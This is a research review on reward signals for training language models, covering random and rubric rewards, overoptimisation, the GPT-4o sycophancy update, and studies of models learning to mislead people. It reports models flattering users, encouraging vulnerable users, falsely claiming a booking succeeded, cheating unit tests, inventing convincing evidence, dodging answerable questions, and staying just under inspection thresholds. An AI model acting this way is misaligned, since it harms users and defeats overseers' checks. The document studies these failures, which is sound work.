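Others think Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

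Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the trained model for signs of memorised answers. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen became more certain of MATH-500's answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo became less certain of the answers and also worse at predicting the full text. The researchers also found neurons in Qwen's middle layers that they could adjust to strengthen or suppress recall of memorised answers. This is good evidence that memorisation contributed to the gains on old tests. It doesn't explain all of Qwen's gains, because Qwen also improved slightly on a newer test that showed no signs of memorisation.

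*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains from random rewards, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. It argues that the result depends on how good the model already is. If 90% of a model's attempts are correct, rewards assigned by coin toss seldom go to mistakes, so training on them does less harm.

The newest explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining, using synthetic arithmetic problems so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Early versions hardly improved even when correct answers earned the reward. Later ones learned from correct rewards but not from random ones. Versions from the final part of pretraining, which used more carefully chosen data, sometimes made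 large gains from random rewards.

To find out whether the quality of the attempts explained this, Mao and colleagues gave an earlier and a later version of the model the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, so something about the model itself mattered, not just how many of its attempts were correct. In another experiment, they replaced every question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs raised a model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%.

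However, the best runs make random rewards look more effective than they usually are. In one set of 16 runs with shared attempts, the later version of OLMo rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run. The average gain across all 16 was only 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs averaged less than half a point. A developer could find the lucky run only by testing all 16 on questions with known answers, so correct answers would still determine which model it kept.

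*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is open, partly because the studies used different models, instructions and clipping. All four explanations imply that random rewards bring out something the model already has, so the gains from random rewards are poor evidence that a developer can do without information about what people want. They do cast doubt on the benefits of any cheap reward that researchers have tested only on Qwen models and old mathematics tests. *Spurious Rewards* recommends including a meaningless reward as a control. This would also be useful in comparisons of human and AI judges, since two judges can tie because neither taught the model much.

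### Learning from agreement or confidence

In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, rewarding a model's most common answer worked nearly as well as rewarding the correct one, and it requires neither people nor an answer key. This works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but nine of 16 attempts give 12 and the other seven give 15. Rewarding the majority makes 12 more common. Once all 16 attempts give 12, they earn the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the model's answer.

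Shao and colleagues also tried a published method that keeps updating the majority answer during training. It reliably improved Qwen models but often did nothing for others. Rewards for confidence have the same weakness, because they encourage confident mistakes as much as confident correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* warns that training a model to be more certain can leave it with poor solutions, and recommends using certainty to stabilise training alongside real rewards. This fits the earlier finding that such training collapses when pushed past what the model knows. These signals cost almost nothing, but a model can't learn from them a preference it doesn't already reflect.

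### From one check to a list of criteria

Most requests have no answer key, but developers can grade responses to some of them with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, which a program can check. A developer can therefore write one rubric in which a program checks some criteria and an AI judge checks the others.

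Partial marks can help when a task is too hard for the model. If all four attempts fail a pass-or-fail test, they each earn 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. A rubric might give the same attempts 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training can favour the attempt that came closest.

The same arithmetic can magnify a judge's small errors. Suppose four essays are equally good, but the judge marks three of them 0.80 and the fourth 0.81. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the fourth essay an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Marks of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for one excellent essay and three worthless ones, would produce the same advantages. A judge that always adds 0.01 for a confident tone will therefore push the model hard towards that tone. A test suite doesn't have this problem because it normally gives equal answers exactly equal marks.

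Rubrics also go out of date more slowly than human comparisons, because a rubric is tied to the request and a developer can use it to grade every later model's answers. This solves part of Christiano's problem of storing feedback. A rubric also avoids the main drawback of a stored answer, since a response can meet the criteria without resembling anything a person wrote. But a stored rubric can still miss faults that only later models make.

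*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recounts that experts first wrote rubrics mainly to test models on open-ended and professional work, and that developers have more recently begun to train on them. Writing rubrics takes expert labour. For example, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 grading criteria for HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. The test has 5,000 conversations about health, with about ten criteria for each.

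If physicians spent half an hour on each conversation at $200 an hour, a set of rubrics that size would take 2,500 hours and cost $500,000. A developer who made ten training passes over the set, with 16 attempts at each request, would grade 800,000 answers. The physicians' work would cost about 63 cents per answer, not counting the AI judge. That is close to the price of a simple human comparison, but the rubrics apply a specialist's standards, and the cost per answer falls each time the developer reuses them.

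Developers can avoid most of this expense by having models write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method that extracts criteria from web pages for each request. It also cites research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone. Other researchers have used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a check of the final answer would accept.

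Rubrics seem able to replace more human feedback when people can write down more of what makes a response good. Most of the rubric judges in Plesner's experiments on professional requests trained useful models, but in Ye and Benton's experiments on short stories, rubrics captured only about a third of the available improvement. A medical answer can earn many of its marks by including particular facts and warnings, but a story can have a clear conflict, vivid details and a surprising ending and still be dull. The studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

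### Does practice on checkable work carry over?

If training on mathematics also made a model better at writing and giving advice, developers would need rubrics and human judgement much less. Researchers in 2026 found clear evidence that training carries over from one checkable task to another. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside tests, four of which came out after the developers had collected the training tasks. On one test of software projects that take hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one before the training.

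Training can carry over between subjects as well. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) used 363 tasks involving documents, calendars and other office tools, none of them in software engineering. The model may have learned to keep track of a long task, which both kinds of work require. But programs can check much of the result in both kinds of work, so these studies don't show that the training improves work that needs human judgement.

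In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested that directly by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 requests each and varying the requests and the reward separately. The reward model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and scored whole answers without seeing an answer key.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME, average of 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
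| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics checked by rule, half chat scored by the reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

These results give both sides some support. Training on mathematics alone produced 45% as much improvement as chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% as much on Arena-Hard, although the model had not trained on any chat requests. But the remaining gap was large, and more checkable questions didn't close it. Another model built on Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues also found that open-ended scores kept rising with more chat requests, whereas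 1,000 requests were enough for most of the improvement on checkable tasks.

Some of the gain from training on mathematics probably came from learning to answer at all. Qwen3-4B-Base had only been through pretraining, so almost any training that teaches it to respond to the request and stop should improve a judge's ratings. The stages of R1's training support this interpretation, since practice on checkable work appears to add much less to a model that can already converse. R1 could already hold a conversation when DeepSeek began reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. That training raised its AIME score by 15 points but its AlpacaEval score by only 5.7, and lowered its Arena-Hard score by 3.8.

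Transfer in the opposite direction is more surprising. Training on chat requests improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on rule-checked mathematics did, though the mathematics training kept a small lead on the AIME. The MATH-500 result suggests that a reward model can teach reasoning without checking any answers, but the random-reward experiments give reason for caution. If training mostly brought out abilities that Qwen already had, many different rewards would produce similar gains, and none of the eight main training runs used a random reward as a control to test for this. Yan and colleagues also found signs of memorised test answers in Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family.

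AI models judged the open-ended answers in both studies, so neither shows how much people would notice the difference. Short chat requests also don't test the work that most worries alignment researchers, such as long plans with hidden faults. The reward model's lead also comes from short training runs. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs used about 61,000 answers, while rules scored about 87 times as many in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek used its own reward models for only 400 steps, so a reward model that does well in a short run may not be safe to use for as long as a program that checks answers.

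## What happens when a weak signal is optimised hard

DeepSeek limited its use of reward models to 400 training steps to avoid overoptimisation, a problem that OpenAI researchers had measured in 2022. When a developer trains a model hard against an imperfect judge, the judge's scores keep rising, but the true quality of the answers can rise for a while and then fall. This matters to the argument from competition because a signal that ruins the product doesn't save the developer money. If customers notice the damage, developers have a commercial reason to go back to careful judgement.

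### A rising score and falling quality

Tracing this fall with human judges would be expensive, since people would have to judge answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. Their "gold" reward model was an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on 90,000 of these choices. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy separately and tracked the gold score.

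They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The latter needs no training. The policy writes n answers to each request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases they measured how far the policy's answers had moved from where they started. The measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in RLHF's penalty. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, the gain in gold score fitted two formulas:

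best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The table uses invented values for best-of-n, with α at 1, β at 0.25 and a proxy score that rises by 1.2 per unit of distance.

| Distance d | Answers per request (n) | Gain in proxy score | True gain |
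|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 148 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

The developer does best with 148 answers per request. Beyond that, the answers get worse as the proxy score rises, and at twice the best distance from the original model, the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that the curve is real.

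In one of their examples, the reversal appears on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would think the sponge was the better answer, so the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people too.

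### Why noise alone doesn't cause the fall

Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally from answer to answer. Picking high-scoring answers then selects for luck as much as for quality, so a gain of 2 in the score brings a true gain of about 1. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions, true quality must keep rising with the score.

Something else has to go wrong for quality to fall, and they mainly suspect a pattern that holds in the comparisons but not outside them. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation produces answers far longer than any in those pairs. By then, extra length no longer helps. A biased signal can therefore become harmful as training continues, whereas a noisy one is mostly just inefficient. AI judges carry this risk of harm if their errors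 are indeed mostly bias.

Better proxy reward models delayed the fall in gold score. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more, although the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

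In these experiments, RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping sooner, though the researchers warned that this could depend on the settings. A developer therefore has to know when to stop, and because the proxy score keeps going up, somebody has to measure true quality during training. If experts compared 1,000 pairs of answers at each of 20 points in training, at $10 a comparison, the checks would cost $200,000, or 0.2% of a $100 million run. Large developers therefore still need careful judgement to detect overoptimisation, and can easily afford it, even when a cheaper signal supplies all the rewards.

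### More labels, fresher labels and other remedies

Since more comparisons help, a developer could try to make up for poor judgement with quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far this goes. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the best achievable true gain grows roughly in proportion to

square root of (the smaller of log M and K)

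Extra labels add little because the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. At Lambert's prices, a budget that buys 10,000 human comparisons buys at least a million from an AI judge. With a million comparisons, log M rises from 9.2 to 13.8, and the achievable gain rises by only about 22%. This estimate favours the AI judge because the formula assumes that any label errors are random, and a modest bias could cancel that advantage. Under the same formula, the KL divergence a policy can safely reach grows with log M, so the hundredfold increase in labels justifies a KL divergence only 50% larger.

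Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it fitted well, though for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted almost as well. They used no human labels, and instead of training policies they used best-of-n and a similar reweighting of sampled answers. Their theory doesn't cover methods that choose comparisons as training proceeds, such as the Google DeepMind method described earlier.

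Collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers should help more, because the reward model is then trained on the kind of answers the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the true gain. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which overoptimisation shrank from round to round, with the improvement starting to level off after three. The later of Meta's 14 rounds for Llama 2 probably added little protection against overoptimisation, though they may have had other benefits.

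Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

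### Equally accurate judges can teach different faults

Newer experiments suggest that with ordinary safeguards, quality stalls more often than it collapses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models for 600 steps, with a penalty for drifting from their starting point, and used two strong reward models as the gold standard. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty.

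A flat average can still hide large differences. One study compared two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were both 79.8% accurate. It then tested the trained policies on ordinary factual questions and on questions about studies, laws, towns and companies that don't exist.

| Policy | Trained against | Factual questions answered correctly | Left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
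|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, so its policies made things up. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, so its policies mostly explained how to look up answers they could have given. The two proxies were equally accurate, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would not have seen this difference.

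The policies already tended to accept wrong answers that the user suggested, and training left this tendency roughly unchanged. The proxies scored such answers about the same as others. An error can thus persist without growing if the proxy does not favour it, though errors that the proxy rewards tend to spread.

Wang and colleagues also tested occasional inspections, much like those Christiano wanted for his cleaning robot. An inspected answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much. They held the average penalty constant, for example by comparing a penalty of 10 on 2% of answers with a penalty of 1 on 20%. Frequent inspections with small penalties worked better than rare ones with large penalties, which were barely better than no inspections. Inspecting 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate, as judged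 by other models, by about four percentage points. Inspecting answers at random was as efficient as targeting suspicious ones. There were also early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered targeted inspections.

Inspecting 20% of the ten million answers in the earlier cost illustration at $1 each would cost $2 million. That is 2% of the cost of a $100 million run but four times the cost of a $500,000 one. However, the experiment used a gold model as the inspector, and a human inspector would have to be just as hard to fool for the result to carry over.

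### When users supply the reward

A well-known commercial case of a weak signal going wrong came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, but it didn't isolate how much the ratings contributed. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

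Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert human testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automatic evaluations looked good, though none tested for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model. The user trial couldn't have corrected the reward, because both measured roughly whether people approved of an answer shortly after reading it.

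The update reached all of OpenAI's users on a Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and on Monday it started to restore the old version. Its main response was to strengthen human inspection. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block future launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good. It still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, and didn't announce that it would replace them with paid comparisons.

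A model that gives bad advice to only a few users would be much harder to notice than one that flatters everybody. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers described to the model as gullible or dependent, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

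Harmful encouragement could easily look like progress in an ordinary trial. Suppose it raises approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 90% and changes nothing for anyone else. Overall approval then rises by 0.8 percentage points. At the time of the GPT-4o update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 2% would be ten million people.

Safeguards had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, which hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting the assistant had to book tickets with a faulty tool. It learned to tell users falsely that their booking had gone through when trained without the filter, and to talk them out of the trip instead when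 trained with it, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

No real users took part, and the researchers admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The model was also small, though they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can find and exploit a small group, and much weaker evidence of how often commercial products do so. (Several companies do train on user behaviour, as "What commercial adoption shows" describes.)

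### When a program supplies the reward

A model can't pass a test suite through flattery, but it can pass without doing the work. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task that is too hard for it. Fifteen are honest and fail. The other passes because it includes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Under GRPO, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest one gets −0.26. If half the attempts had solved the task honestly, each success would have had an advantage of only +1, so GRPO reinforces a rare cheat on a hard task nearly four times as strongly as an honest success on a moderate one. This is one reason people who build training tasks revise their graders so many times.

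More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on tests might start to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers had already found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated requests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a check for the same effect in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on unit tests during reinforcement learning. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, as did the comparison models. The researchers then looked for subtler problems and found that, as training went on, the cheating model became more deceptive on a test involving its tools, while a comparison model became less so.

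Cheating on tests therefore didn't produce a generally hostile model here, but it accompanied a narrower kind of dishonesty. The same paper also reports that an internal feature associated with misalignment was more active in GPT-4o models trained to cheat than in models trained on secure code, though less active than in broadly misaligned models. A developer who relied only on the main test would have seen a perfect result. In both this case and the study of simulated users, standard tests missed a fault that appeared only in situations resembling the training.

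### Human judges can be misled too

Careful comparisons by people can fail in the same way as user ratings and test suites, because models can find ways to satisfy people with wrong answers too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could spot a model's mistakes before and after training.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other task, ten students with experience of programming had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run tests of their own. The researchers knew the correct answers. They used three different rewards in training:

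| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to judgements made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

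People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The question-answering models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong choice. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. In one case, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

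Only some of the results count against human feedback in the strict sense. The reward for programs came from an automatic check that the researchers designed to imitate how their evaluators worked, and it agreed with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. The result for programs therefore shows what happens when a signal has the same weaknesses as a hurried person, whether or not a person supplies it.

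Time limits also made the evaluators' work much harder. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An evaluator with three minutes could therefore read a fifth of a passage. Giving people enough time to read everything would have cost at least five times as much per judgement. This supports paying for better judgement, but developers buy comparisons that take a few minutes each, which may be closer to these hurried judgements.

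Wen and colleagues found that rewarding the models for correct answers largely solved the problem. The models improved, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. In the programming task, about 34 tests checked whether an answer was correct, so a thorough automatic check did better than a signal that resembled human judgement. However, people had written those tests without a time limit, which fits the view that human judgement moves to an earlier stage of the process.

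Paid raters still have one advantage over users. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses and has to find tricks that work on most people. Wen's study shows that such tricks exist, and that they can go unnoticed because the developer's own staff, who would check the answers, have the same weaknesses as the raters. Gao's curves don't measure this problem at all, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition in that study.

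### Which failures would cost a developer money

Low quality restores the value of careful judgement only if someone notices the fault, connects it with the model, and switches to another provider or at least complains. This is much more likely for some of the faults described above than for others, and the table gives a rough estimate for each.

| Fault | Who would notice, and when | Likely effect on the developer |
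|---|---|---|
| Flattering everyone | Many users, within days | Embarrassment and a withdrawn update |
| Refusing simple factual questions | The user, at once | Users switch to a competitor |
| Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | The user, before or at departure | Complaints and refunds |
| Code that passes the tests but is wrong | The customer's own customers, weeks later | Some loss, but the customer's programmers may get the blame |
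| Inventing plausible details | Only a user who checks | Little, unless the error causes a loss |
| Arguing well for a wrong answer | Hardly anyone | Approval goes up |
| Encouraging a vulnerable minority | Perhaps their families or doctors | Approval and use go up |

Competition should correct the first three without help from alignment researchers. The GPT-4o episode supports this, since OpenAI began the withdrawal about three days after the rollout ended. The episode shows that a company will act on a visible fault, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for lost customers or revenue, so it doesn't show whether the company lost much business.

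How the market responds to faulty code depends on whether customers trace the faults to the coding assistant that wrote it. A large company might do this by comparing error rates under two assistants over several months, but the owner of the online shop in the earlier example probably wouldn't. Such faults give AI developers some reason to pay for careful judgement, but this incentive is weaker and takes longer to appear than the harm would justify.

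In the last two rows, developers have an incentive to leave the fault in place, because removing it would mean paying for careful judgement and losing some approval or use. A developer could do this without bad intent, since they might see only that the new version does better in trials. Laws, lawsuits or press coverage could change the incentive, but only after someone had discovered the behaviour.

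Finding the fault might not cost much. If 1% of conversations concern personal problems and 2% of those involve a vulnerable user, one conversation in 5,000 could show the fault. Someone who read 15,000 conversations at random would have a 95% chance of finding it, at a cost of $150,000 if each took $10 to read. Reading only conversations about personal problems would cut the number to about 150 and the cost to $1,500. Williams and colleagues explain that outside researchers can't easily run this check, because it requires conversations like those the model saw in training. The developer has them, but may have no commercial reason to pay anyone to read them.

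## What commercial adoption shows

AI companies have paid people to judge their models' outputs since at least 2022, so human feedback was evidently not too expensive for them to use. How strongly this supports the view that human feedback will survive depends on why companies bought it and what else they could have bought at the time.

### The argument over ChatGPT

In early 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. They cared because safety researchers had developed RLHF and might have sped up dangerous AI by making chatbots profitable.

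Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now." He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway.

Habryka found this confusing, because RLHF seemed to him almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he attributed at least half of that to RLHF. Apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, he knew of no company focused on making models more capable that had built its own RLHF system.

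Christiano had other explanations. OpenAI's underlying models had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and the company had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so people were going to be surprised sooner or later. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good conversations.

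Part of the disagreement was about scale. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size for ChatGPT as a whole. The bank UBS then estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. But user numbers don't show how much of the effect came from RLHF and how much from ChatGPT being a free and convenient website.

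To prove his case, Christiano would need a chatbot that succeeded without RLHF, with the same underlying model and the same kind of launch. He would also need to show that people with no link to the original researchers would have adopted RLHF once it became useful. He believed John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have done so or found something equally good. Habryka wasn't convinced by this example because he thought Schulman was motivated by safety. Habryka would need to show that the chatbot without RLHF would have earned much less, and that its developers would have been slow to find a substitute.

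### Two imperfect experiments

The closest to a direct comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Other participants warned that OpenAI might also have used different data for the two models.

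This comparison has a bigger problem as a measure of the value of human feedback. One participant, citing OpenAI's index of its models, said the earlier model had learned from the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. People had therefore judged the outputs used to train both models. If the difference between the models was small, reinforcement learning may have added little, but the human judgements could still have been very valuable.

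Habryka drew his evidence from the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became known as Sydney and was often hostile to users. An outside researcher had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and on that basis Habryka argued that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could steer it by planting text for it to find.

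The two men may both have been partly right. One participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. Suppose a model trained by imitation gives a scandalous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and one trained with RLHF does so once in 100,000. Someone who compares a hundred ordinary answers from each will probably see no difference. But ChatGPT had roughly 13 million daily visitors in January 2023. At that many conversations a day, the first model would give 13,000 scandalous answers and the second 130, so a large company might launch only the second.

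Both men were comparing reinforcement learning with imitation, so neither's case depended on human feedback being better than a cheaper judge. Christiano, the researcher who did most to show that human feedback was affordable, mentioned that he and his colleagues had discussed a future in which models could predict people's judgements well enough that developers wouldn't need to collect new human data.

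### Who wanted human feedback first

In 2021, Cotra doubted that profit-motivated people were using human feedback more than safety researchers were, because "it doesn't seem that profitable yet." Christiano similarly wrote that his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have worked on it later, when it mattered.

If they are right, safety researchers took up human feedback before it was profitable, and companies spread it after it became so. A participant in a related discussion expected companies to adopt RLHF by default, because their products would otherwise embarrass them. Christiano agreed that companies would have adopted it eventually, but thought the early research had made it happen sooner.

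This history makes adoption poor evidence that companies will pay for safety. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful has a negative alignment tax, meaning the developer gains by using it. Suppose human feedback costs $10 million and brings in $100 million because users like the results. A company that cares only about profit would pay for it, but might refuse to spend another $10 million on finding advice that harms a small group of users if those users keep coming back.

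### What developers say about their rewards now

Companies now have alternatives that didn't exist when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, so their recent choices are better evidence than their original ones. But most companies describe these choices only in part. The table lists what five developers have disclosed. An empty cell doesn't mean the developer never uses that kind of reward.

| Developer | People judging outputs | AI judges | Programs and users | What remains unclear |
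|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contractors' rankings for InstructGPT (2022) | | Checked maths and code for o1; users' ratings for a GPT-4o update (2025) | Who or what judges answers against the Model Spec |
| Anthropic | Comparisons of helpfulness (2022) | Claude's rankings of possible responses (2026) | | What share of the rankings Claude produces |
| DeepSeek | Checks on rewritten reasoning for R1 (2025) | V3's choices between answers | Maths answers and code tests | How much each reward added in the last stage |
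| Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) | | GPT-4o's scores for Tülu 3 | | Little, since the recipe is open |
| Cursor | | | Whether users keep Composer's edits or complain | How often a kept edit is good code |

The clearest change is that Anthropic and DeepSeek have used their own models to compare answers, work that developers once gave to contractors. Neither company has shown that models do this better than people, but both evidently thought a model was good enough for at least some of it.

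Developers have also changed how much reinforcement learning they do, and on what tasks. Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers have since added many other kinds of task, especially office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Grading is typically automatic, using either a test or a language model with a rubric. Barber and Denain add that people in the industry tend to treat RLHF as separate from this work, and that different companies are often involved.

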